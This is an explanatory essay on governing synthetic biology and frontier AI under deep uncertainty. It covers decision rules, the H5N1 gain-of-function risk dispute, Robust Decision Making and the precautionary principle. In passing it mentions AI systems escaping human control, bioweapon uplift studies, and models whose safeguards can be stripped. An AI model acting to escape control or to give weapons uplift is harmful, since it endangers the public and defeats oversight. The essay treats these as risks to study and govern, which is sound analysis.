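# Governing synthetic biology and AI under deep uncertainty: benefits, commercial pressure and long-term risks

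## What makes synthetic biology and AI hard to govern?

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, systems and organisms, usually by writing or editing DNA. Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. These models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce computer code or carry out tasks on a computer. Governments hope both technologies will bring medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. They also face possible harms that nobody can reliably quantify, including engineered pathogens and AI systems that escape human control. Governments have to set rules while firms and rival states stand to gain by moving first.

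### What the two technologies do now

Synthetic biologists design a DNA sequence, build it, test what it does in a cell, and use the result to improve the next design. Some of this work has reached hospitals. In CAR T-cell therapy, doctors remove some of a patient's immune cells, add a gene that makes them attack the cancer, and return them to the body. *The convergence of AI and synthetic biology*, a 2025 review by Groff-Vindman, Trump and colleagues, reports that the treatment has been effective against some lymphomas, which are cancers of the immune system. The treatment costs several hundred thousand dollars, and the cells sometimes damage healthy tissue.

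Research has gone beyond editing existing cells. The University of Minnesota's July 2026 announcement, *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle*, describes SpudCell, which Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams assembled entirely from non-living chemicals. SpudCell takes in nutrients, grows, copies its genome and divides. Its genome has about 90,000 pairs of DNA letters, compared with about 3 billion in the human genome. When the researchers gave some cells a genetic change that made them grow faster, those cells outcompeted the originals within five generations.

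Reproduction also creates the field's most credible risk of large-scale harm. Groff-Vindman and colleagues describe a harmful organism, created by accident or on purpose, that escapes and spreads uncontrolled, perhaps with no countermeasure able to stop it.

Studies in people have found that AI chatbots built for mental health care bring small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A credible risk of large-scale harm emerged in December 2026, when the US government stated that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, then announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #87*.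 An attacker who learned of such weaknesses before engineers replaced the affected systems might read or forge messages that banks and hospitals assume to be secure.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Nobody can calculate the likelihood of the two harms as they could the odds of a die. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A fair die is a case of risk. Each face has a one in six chance, so a casino can set prices that cover its losses over many throws. Nobody can calculate such a price when the odds are unknown. Knight thought profit persists despite competition because entrepreneurs earn it by committing themselves before anyone can work out the odds, which means the uncertainty that troubles regulators is also part of what attracts investors.

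A new drug starts out as a case of uncertainty in Knight's sense, because nobody knows before the trials how often it will injure the liver. But doctors broadly agree on how a drug could do that, and everyone agrees that liver failure is bad. Only the injury rate is missing, and a trial can estimate it. Suppose that 3,000 patients take the drug and none suffers the injury. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. The trial has turned much of the uncertainty into risk, and if the injury turns up later, doctors can stop prescribing the drug.

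Suppose a laboratory has engineered a mosquito to pass a gene that makes females sterile on to nearly all its offspring. The aim is to wipe out a species that carries malaria. Ecologists may disagree about which equations describe the gene's spread, whether it could cross into related species, and how the loss would affect animals that eat mosquitoes. They have no series of similar releases from which to estimate probabilities. Even people who accept the same forecast can disagree about whether it is right to end a species to save children.

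Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, working at the policy research organisation RAND, gave a name to this condition. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, defined deep uncertainty as a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, three things:

- the models that connect the main driving forces to outcomes;
- the probabilities to attach to the key variables in those models;
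- the value to place on the different outcomes.

The definition joins its three parts with "and/or", so a problem with any one of them is enough to qualify, and strictly speaking the untested drug qualifies too. The mosquito is a much harder case because all three are problems at once, and the obvious remedy, a field trial, would itself release the mosquito.

The counterpart in AI is "loss of control", a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find this implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the disagreement to different views of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. These are disputes about how to model the risk, and there are no past cases that could settle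 them.

Conventional risk assessment has a long record of success with mature technologies but struggles with synthetic biology and AI, according to Linkov, Trump and colleagues in *Moving Towards Comparative, Collaborative, and Integrative Risk Governance for Emerging Technologies*. It needs substantial data on hazards and exposure, which new technologies have not yet produced. It also assumes that experts can list the possible consequences in advance, but both technologies act on ecosystems and societies where one effect sets off another. In addition, an innovation often falls across several policy areas whose officials are used to working separately. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that expert predictions under these conditions can do political harm by undermining trust and getting in the way of good decisions.

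Some data are missing for legal reasons. Testing directly whether an AI model helps people make a biological weapon might violate national security law or the treaty that bans such weapons, so researchers mostly use harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models would help novices build biological weapons, but in 2025 they and other AI developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule it out.

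### The problem of timing

Regulators often cannot wait for the uncertainty to clear. In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980), a British scholar of technology policy, observed that a society seldom knows about a technology's harmful effects while it can still change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody can foresee the social effects well enough to justify it. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control". He did not expect better forecasting to solve it, and preferred decisions that people can correct at low cost if they turn out wrong. More recently, Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, have connected his work with current arguments about who should answer for the consequences of innovation.

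SpudCell is still at an early stage. Adamala and partners have founded Biotic, an institution that aims to give synthetic-cell laboratories common protocols and a shared basic design. Those standards would be easy to change now, but nobody knows yet what people will build on them.

AI fits the scheme less neatly because its regulators can face both halves of Collingridge's dilemma at once. By the start of 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI and companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, so the technology had already become hard to change. Yet each generation of models brings abilities whose effects are as hard to predict as those of a new invention.

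Legislation takes time even when a parliament knows exactly what it wants. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes the classic pattern, in which technologies emerge and the law is always trying to catch up. Gary Marchant and other legal scholars call this lag the "pacing problem". The paper's main remedy is adaptive regulation, meaning rules designed from the start to be reviewed and changed. As an example of the lag in biology, Groff-Vindman and colleagues note that in 2025 the guidelines for DNA synthesis screening, in which sellers of synthetic DNA check orders and customers, were still only recommendations.

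The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose measures that are ineffective or harmful. For instance, defenders and attackers use the same methods to find software flaws, so broadly restricting those methods could make computer networks less safe. But waiting for conclusive evidence may leave citizens exposed in the meantime. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel warned that clear evidence may come too late to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

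Evidence about AI also goes out of date. "Uplift studies" compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with the internet alone. Early studies of weapons-related tasks found little or no effect, though some had few participants, who may not have been representative. A later study found that a newer model without its safeguards helped people substantially with tasks meant to stand in for acquiring a bioweapon. Because a reassuring result about one generation of models is weak evidence about the next, waiting for better evidence is less attractive than it is for a drug, whose chemistry stays the same.

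### Why mistakes can cost so much

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In one early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to an AI tool for making molecules less toxic so that it produced more toxic ones. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, a skill that could help someone develop a vaccine or cause harm. Regulators often cannot ban the harmful use separately because it relies on the same knowledge and tools as the beneficial one.

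An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. If an organism escapes from a laboratory, the neighbours may fall ill, and if someone uses an AI image generator to make fake intimate pictures, the victim suffers the distress. Neither loss appears in the developer's accounts, so a company that weighs only its own costs and revenues will tend to spend less on safety than the people at risk would want.

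A tail risk is a possible outcome with extreme harm and a low or unknown probability. Uncertainty about the probability can make it very hard to decide how much priority the risk deserves. If an accident that would kill a million people has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year, the expected toll is one death a year, and most governments would give priority to other problems. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is a thousand deaths a year. Experts who cannot distinguish between these probabilities don't know whether the hazard is minor or major. Ten years without an accident would do little to help them, because that is the likely outcome at either probability.

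A step is irreversible if nobody can practically undo it. Developers of "open-weight" AI models publish the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and cannot recall a model once others have copied it. An organism that reproduces in the wild may be just as hard to take back. Delay can also do irreversible harm. If regulators hold up a treatment by a year and it later proves safe, the patients who died waiting are also a permanent loss, though a much less visible one.

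### Where the two technologies differ and where they meet

Few developers can build frontier AI because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Who controls a finished model depends on how its developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can modify or withdraw it, but once a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, easily remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring.

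Many laboratories can work in synthetic biology, but each needs physical materials, equipment and skilled staff. Some experts think these requirements still hold back most novices who might want to build a weapon. Oversight of AI can focus on a few companies before release, whereas oversight of synthetic biology has to look for points where materials change hands. At a later stage, synthetic biology becomes harder to govern than AI, because organisms can copy themselves and, as the SpudCell experiment showed on a small scale, can be subject to natural selection.

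Synthetic biology and AI meet in biological design tools, which predict the shapes of proteins, propose new ones and, increasingly, write longer stretches of DNA. Researchers recently used one to generate the complete genome of a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. It was the first time anyone had designed at that scale with generative AI. Many AI designs fail when built, so laboratory testing remains necessary, but testing a batch of computer-made candidates is much faster than devising each one by hand. Chat interfaces now let people without specialist training operate some of these tools. Experts disagree about whether this help benefits novices more than people who already know how to do harm.

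Design tools also put some biological capability into software, which is easy to copy. A 2025 survey by Webster and colleagues, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the best-performing tools therefore met both criteria. Another survey, of 375 biological AI tools, found safeguards of any kind in only 3%. Governments can restrict such tools, which would hinder the drug and vaccine research that relies on them, or leave them open and focus on DNA synthesis, which is still a physical step.

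## How can benefits and risks be weighed without reliable probabilities?

Decision theory offers several rules for choosing a policy when nobody knows what it will lead to. The rules differ in how much officials must know about probabilities, and they can give different answers to the same problem.

Suppose a company has engineered a microbe that cleans polluted soil but may harm the wider ecosystem. Officials can let the company release it everywhere now, release it in stages at a few monitored sites, or ban it. The numbers below are invented and measure all benefits and losses on one scale, with a ban at zero.

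| Policy | Payoff if harmless | Payoff if harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −1,000 |
| Staged release | +70 | −80 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

### Four rules applied to one decision

The expected value of a policy is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If the chance of harm is 1%, releasing now has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. The expected value is 0.99 × 70 − 0.01 × 80 = 68.5 for staged release and 0 for the ban, so officials who maximise expected value release the microbe now. The rule suits an agency that makes thousands of similar decisions, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out.

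If the chance of harm is p, releasing now is worth 100 − 1,100p, staged release is worth 70 − 150p, and the ban is worth 0. Releasing now is therefore best when p is below about 3.2% (30/950), staged release is best from there to about 47% (70/150), and the ban is best above that. Officials don't need an exact probability to choose among them. If their advisers could say only that p lay between 5% and 40%, that would be enough to choose staged release. A range of 1% to 5% would not be enough, because releasing now is better at the low end and staged release is better at the high end.

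Maximin needs no probabilities. Officials look at the worst outcome of each policy and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −1,000, −80 and 0, so they choose the ban. People who defend the precautionary principle, which allows or requires protective action before harm is proved, sometimes appeal to this rule. The rule is weak because it ignores everything else in the table. Officials would ban the microbe even if its benefit were a million points or the chance of harm were one in a billion. They would also treat the pollution left in the ground as no loss.

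Minimax regret does count that loss. A policy's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. If the microbe is harmless, the ban gives up the 100 points that immediate release would have brought.

| Policy | Regret if harmless | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged release | 30 | 80 | 80 |
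| Ban | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Officials choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is staged release. Awkwardly, under this rule, adding a bad option can change the choice between two better ones. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would lose 500 points if the microbe were harmless and gain 50 if it were harmful. Nobody would choose it, since its largest regret is 600. But it raises the best payoff in the harmful case from 0 to 50, which raises the largest regret of staged release to 130. The ban's largest regret is still 100, so officials following the rule should now switch to the ban.

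The remaining approach is to look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures instead of best in one. Suppose advisers believe the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 20% and cannot narrow it further. Across that range, the expected value of staged release is at most 29 points below that of the best policy, while releasing now can fall up to 160 points below it and the ban up to 99. Officials can defend staged release to advisers at either end of the range, although those who are sure the chance is tiny will resent the lost 29 points.

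### How two estimates came to differ by a factor of 40 million

Real experts can disagree by far more than this. In 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam announced that it had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread between mammals, as Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* recounts. H5N1 kills about 60% of people with known infections but does not spread easily from person to person. Experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities are often called "gain-of-function" research. Supporters said the work would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic.

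Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger by multiplying three quantities. US high-containment laboratories recorded four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory each year. In epidemic models, one such infection had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. These figures imply a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year that a laboratory starts a pandemic. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of humanity, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the altered virus would kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The death toll would then be about 20 million to 1.6 billion (the paper first printed lower figures, which were too small for its inputs). The expected toll is roughly 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

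In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier used the same records to argue that an infection in his own laboratory that then spread to others would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Compared step for step, his probability is about 40 million times lower. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed nearly every step of his argument in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

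| Fouchier's assumption | Cuts the estimate by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and only ten people have access to the laboratory | about 14 | Zero recorded cases does not mean zero risk, and laboratories under-report infections |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent accidents | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
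| Vaccination protects workers | about 3 | The accident records already include many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs stop an infection after exposure | 5 | Someone has to notice the exposure, and the records already reflect prompt treatment |
| A vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic, and only if the drugs work on the new strain |
| Quarantine keeps the worker away from other people | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and again someone has to notice |
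| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | The experiments were meant to reveal what could spread in people |

The choice of accident data explains a factor of only about 14, and even that is doubtful. By the same reasoning as with the 3,000 drug-trial patients, seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15% a year. This is close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

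The two factors of 100 matter much more, since together they make the estimate 10,000 times smaller. Both depend on someone noticing the exposure in time. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed and then spreads at the ordinary rate of 5% to 60%, the overall chance of spread is at least 0.5% to 6%, however well drugs and quarantine work in the other nine cases. Fouchier's figure was at most 0.003%. He multiplied the factors as if the safeguards were separate barriers, but one human mistake can get past several of them at once. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff took dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was safe, so sealed cabinets in the original laboratory could not have protected the people who received it.

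Fouchier had good reasons to estimate a lower risk than the average laboratory's record would suggest. His safeguards went well beyond the standard ones, and his critics agreed that a risk assessment should give them some weight. He also knew of no infections in a decade of flu transmission studies, and pointed out that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years. But these reasons did not establish how much lower the estimate should be. He acknowledged that nobody had measured the effect of each safeguard, yet called his numbers conservative.

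The two sides also disagreed about how deadly the virus would be. Fouchier noted that no ferret infected through the air had died. His critics replied that only six ferrets had caught the virus that way, which is statistically compatible with a death rate of up to 46%. They also thought that he could not play down the danger to people without weakening the case for the research. If three in four of the altered strains were mild in humans, the risk would fall by three-quarters, but health officials who used the mutations to decide which natural strains to watch would pick the wrong strain three times out of four.

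The benefits of this kind of research are still disputed. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in *High Risk Research* (2026) that it has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines.

### What a thousand-page assessment could establish

The US government commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits independently. In its 2016 report, the firm estimated that an accidental infection occurs in US flu and coronavirus laboratories every 3 to 8.5 years, with about a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic, according to Undark. Together, these figures imply a pandemic roughly every 750 to 2,100 years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* took a yearly probability of 0.002% to 0.1% from the same report, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 50,000 years.

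Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, estimated that one laboratory working on altered bird flu has a 1 in 5.6 million chance of starting a pandemic each year. That sounds safe, but a pandemic of the size he assumed would kill 90 million people, so the expected toll is about 16 deaths per laboratory each year. Klotz, who opposes nearly all such research, argued that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects with that expected toll. Both figures look more solid than the evidence behind them. Klotz combined numbers from Gryphon's draft report with his own assumption that the virus would kill 5% of those infected. As he points out, Gryphon's researchers knew of no accidental infections in these laboratories, but assumed for the draft that three had gone unrecorded in about 100 laboratories over 20 years.

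Klotz's estimate of 16 deaths is far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's range but far above any estimate based on Fouchier's probability, which implies about one death every 20 years even with the largest death toll used in the dispute. An official who maximised expected value could justify stopping the research or continuing it, depending on whose numbers they used.

Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who worked at Gryphon, warned against relying on the absolute figures in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, because missing data had forced them to measure relative risk instead. Human error was the largest source of danger in their models. In one scenario, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found so little data on mistakes in biology laboratories that they borrowed error rates from industries such as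 aerospace and nuclear power. The US had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents, and apparently nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories were operating.

Estimates of relative risk were still useful because officials can use them to decide which experiments need the closest review. Gryphon's summary in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), prepared for the US government's biosecurity advisers, concluded that a flu strain that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits carried less total risk than the natural 1918 flu virus. This ranking does not show whether the benefits of the riskiest experiment justify doing it, and Ritterson and Casagrande concede that the lack of absolute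 numbers left the acceptable level of risk unsettled.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Robust Decision Making, developed by Lempert and colleagues at RAND, reverses the usual order of analysis. Analysts normally try to agree on probabilities and then calculate the best policy. Here they begin with the policies and ask under what conditions each would fail. The work has four main steps, which they often repeat:

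1. Officials and the people affected list their goals, the policies they could adopt and the things they don't know. Analysts build a computer model that connects them.
2. The analysts run every policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate a policy's successes from its failures. A statistical program might show that a water plan fails mainly when demand rises quickly and rainfall drops.
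4. They revise the policies to deal with those failures, often by adding a warning sign to monitor and an action to take if it appears. Then they test the new versions.

In the microbe example, the third step would show that releasing now does badly once the chance of harm passes 3.2%, while staged release does so only at very high chances. Officials could then achieve more by improving staged release than by arguing about the probability. They might add a rule that halts the trials if the microbe turns up outside the test sites. Suppose this lowers the payoff by 5 points if the microbe is harmless and halves the loss if it is harmful, making the payoffs +65 and −40. The largest regret then falls from 80 to 40, and the revised policy beats the ban as long as the chance of harm is below about 62%.

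In an early application to climate policy, Lempert and David Robalino asked whether governments should use a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, both or neither to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, including how quickly new technologies would become cheaper and how much damage climate change would do. They kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced the economic and energy record of the previous 50 years, and from these they used a search program to pick 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible. Emissions in the middle of the 21st century varied by up to a factor of ten across these futures.

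The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than subsidies alone or no action. The tax alone was best when new technologies faced few barriers and climate damage was small. The combination was only slightly worse in those futures, but the tax alone could be much worse in the others. That made the combination the robust choice, and it also had the smallest maximum regret. The researchers drew a chart that showed people the better policy for whatever probabilities they believed. Because the main results rested on only six of the 30 uncertainties, the researchers also ran a computer search of the rest, which found no futures that would overturn the conclusion.

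Water planners have since used the method for the Colorado River, where it helped rival users agree on what threatened their supply and how they could adapt.

### Attempts to apply these methods to AI and synthetic biology

Some writers want to do the same for AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that can cope with almost any of them. It suggests starting with a software model that several AI policy groups could share. *Rebooting AI Governance*, on the same forum, also recommends deep-uncertainty methods, partly because the effects of AI depend on how people and institutions respond as well as on the technology. When that proposal appeared, models of AI governance had mostly used game theory and conventional economics, and nobody seemed to have put the new approach into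 practice.

Such a model would be harder to build than the climate one. Lempert and Robalino could discard any future that did not fit 50 years of data. There is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control, so analysts would have little basis for discarding simulated futures. The method may be more useful for narrower questions about AI, such as how quickly banks could replace weakened cryptography under different assumptions about attackers.

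Expert scoring is a simpler method than simulation. In *Societal Risk Evaluation Scheme (SRES)*, Cummings and Kuzma (2017) asked a panel to score four possible applications of synthetic biology, including bringing back the extinct passenger pigeon and engineering microbes to supply crops with nitrogen. The 35 experts who completed the survey came from fields such as bioengineering, ecology, law and philosophy. They judged health and environmental hazards, whether people could manage or reverse the effects, and how worried the public would be. How controllable and familiar an application seemed had an important influence on its overall ranking.

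A regulator could use these scores to decide which application to study first, even if the odds of disaster are unknown. However, the scores are opinions from people who chose to take part, and Cummings and Kuzma advised caution in using them for current decisions.

### Objections and replies

A common criticism of robustness is that it hides value judgements in the choice of scenarios. In the microbe example, officials considered chances of harm between 0.1% and 20%, and staged release was the best policy over most of that range. If they instead consider every chance from 0% to 100%, the ban is best over most of the range, because it is the best policy everywhere above 47%. The result changes because officials chose to include more possibilities, without learning anything new about the microbe.

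Defenders reply that every method involves such choices. The −1,000 in the table reflects a judgement about how much a damaged ecosystem matters compared with clean soil, and Fouchier's factors of 100 were judgements too. In Robust Decision Making, people with opposing interests can add their own futures and argue about what counts as success. Lempert believes this could help repair strained relations between experts, decision-makers and the public.

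That reply is convincing only if outsiders can follow the analysis. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who advised on the gain-of-function review, told Undark that Gryphon's team had been conscientious but that its report was "essentially unauditable". Rocco Casagrande, who led the team, agreed that the report was too complex and said that readers could find support in it for whatever case they wanted to make. A simulation with 30 uncertain inputs could also be too complex to audit.

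Another objection is that people who refuse to use probabilities can be exploited. Suppose an agency holds two insurance contracts. One pays 100 if a technology proves harmful, and the other pays 100 if it proves harmless, so together they are certain to pay 100. An official who applies maximin to each contract separately will sell each one for 1, because its worst payout is zero. The agency then has 2 instead of a guaranteed 100. The official could avoid this loss by judging the contracts together. But regulators often decide cases one at a time, and a firm that understands their rule could choose the order in which it brings them.

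Relying on predictions also allows manipulation. Opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it without discussing whether the policy is sensible. If its supporters have shown that it works under many forecasts, casting doubt on one of them achieves much less.

Economists and philosophers who favour expected value also argue that nobody can avoid probabilities. An official who weighs the payoffs in the table and prefers the ban to staged release is acting as if the chance of harm were above 47%, even if they never say so. Users of Robust Decision Making can accept much of this argument. They often introduce probabilities at the end, by calculating how likely the bad futures would have to be for another policy to be better. An official who cannot estimate the chance of harm from scratch may still have a view on whether it is above 47%.

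Maximin also gives officials no basis for choosing between options if they can imagine an equally terrible outcome for each one. For example, a ban on AI-designed vaccines might leave people defenceless in a pandemic, while allowing them might help someone to design a pathogen. Robust Decision Making is less vulnerable to this problem because analysts compare how policies perform across the whole set of futures and can look for a new policy when all the existing ones do badly.

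Writing in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that critics often misunderstand what kind of method it is. He defends it as a heuristic, a practical procedure that helps institutions make effective decisions, not as a rival theory of what makes a choice right. On this view, whether agencies that use the method choose better policies matters more than whether it satisfies every axiom of rational choice. Researchers have done some laboratory and field evaluations, but too few to settle whether it leads to better policies. The models are also too expensive for many agencies that might want to try the method.

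## When does uncertainty justify precaution?

Many governments have adopted some form of the precautionary principle, the idea of acting before anyone has proved harm. These forms differ so much that people arguing about the principle often have different versions in mind.

### Three versions of the principle

Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit agreed to the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under its Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. The principle rules out few other reasons for inaction, so a government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much.

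The *Wingspread Statement*, which scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998, is more demanding. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Sierra Club, a US environmental group, went further still in *We support the precautionary principle* (2001). It wanted proponents to prove "harmlessness", and it dropped the word "cost-effective" from the sentence it took from Rio. No company could literally meet that standard, because even 3,000 patients without an injury cannot rule out an injury rate of 1 in 1,000.

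Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials first identify a possible danger and evaluate the science as fully as they can. Any measure should be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and be open to review as new data arrive. They may do nothing, fund research or, in some cases, impose a total ban. Companies already have to prove that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For other products, officials may shift the burden of proof only case by case.

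Under the Rio wording, officials could not refuse to pay for cheap monitoring of the soil-cleaning microbe just because nobody had proved harm. Under the Wingspread wording, the microbe would probably stay in the laboratory until the company had shown it to be safe. The Commission's procedure might well lead to a staged release with a date for review, but it leaves politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (2002) called the precautionary approach "deeply ambiguous" and warned that governments could use it to disguise protectionism, a danger the Commission had acknowledged.

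### Does the principle forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, argued that a strong version of the principle cannot guide anyone. His argument has four steps:

1. A strong version tells regulators to block any step that might seriously harm health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and blocking it is expensive.
2. Regulation is also a step that can cause serious harm, for instance by keeping a useful product from people or pushing them towards a dangerous substitute.
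3. The evidence for harm from regulation is often at least as good as the speculative evidence that the rule accepts against a technology.
4. The rule therefore blocks the regulation as well as the technology. Doing nothing can also cause harm, so the rule blocks every option, including the precautions it was meant to support.

Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seemed useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice new and vivid dangers more than familiar ones, and losses more than benefits they never received.

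The second step has good support. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when the country shut down its reactors and electricity prices rose. They estimated that cutting back on heating caused more deaths than the accident itself. When the US government ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in July 2026, specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) similarly warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

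The first step is weaker because few official texts are so strict. The Rio wording requires very little, and the Commission tells officials to consider the costs of acting. Even the Wingspread group asked decision-makers to examine every alternative, including no action. Defenders can also say that the principle was meant to cover new activities, not regulation. That removes the contradiction, but deaths caused by withholding a safe vaccine are as bad as deaths caused by an unsafe one.

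In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel (2015) formulates the principle to account for the harm that precautions themselves can do. Each use of the principle combines a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. One example would be: "If there is a scientifically plausible way for an activity to cause a catastrophe, restrict it." The remedy must also be proportionate, which means consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the rule used to justify it does not also forbid it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent remedies. A moderate carbon tax can pass the consistency test because unchecked warming could plausibly cause a catastrophe, while the tax would slow some industries but has no comparable route to disaster.

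Steel's reply works when the two sides of a decision are this unequal, but it is less helpful with the microbe. A rule that covers any serious harm to health forbids both releasing the microbe and banning it, since the pollution left in the soil may also make people ill. A ban is consistent with the rule if it covers only the irreversible loss of an ecosystem. Steel lets officials adjust the rule until it recommends something, but the company and its opponents will want different adjustments. They can also argue about which harms are plausible. A lobbyist could claim, for example, that a carbon tax might lead to a recession and then to a war.

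If both options could plausibly end in catastrophe, as with banning or allowing AI-designed vaccines, no remedy passes the rule's test, so the rule can't guide the choice. Steel has therefore shown that a precautionary rule need not contradict itself, but his version mainly helps when only one option risks catastrophe. Sunstein's position is close to this. He supports special precautions against catastrophes of unknown probability, which resembles a limited use of maximin, as long as regulators also weigh the costs and new risks of those precautions.

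### The case for permission by default

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer (2016) reverses the burden of proof, arguing that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. The best argument for this comes from Aaron Wildavsky (1988), who wrote in *Searching for Safety* that societies discover most dangers, and most remedies, through trial and error. The wealth and knowledge they gain along the way also help them cope with dangers nobody predicted. A regulator who allows no trial without a guarantee against error stops this learning and may make people less safe.

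Officials also have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve a drug that kills people, the victims' families know whom to blame, but patients who would have been saved by a blocked drug may never hear of it. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the legal scholar Alta Charo said that requiring approval before sale reduces risk but slows innovation and favours large companies that have been through the process before. She also recalled that a US threat assessment listed gene editing among weapons of mass destruction in 2016. Later assessments called it a technology to watch, and eventually they left it out.

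Trial and error works best when mistakes are small and people can see them, trace their cause and fix them. Charo's example of a permissive system was food, most of which goes on sale without approval and comes off the shelves if there is a problem. That can work for a contaminated sauce that makes people ill within days, but it would not have worked for asbestos, which can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in.

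### Late action and false alarms

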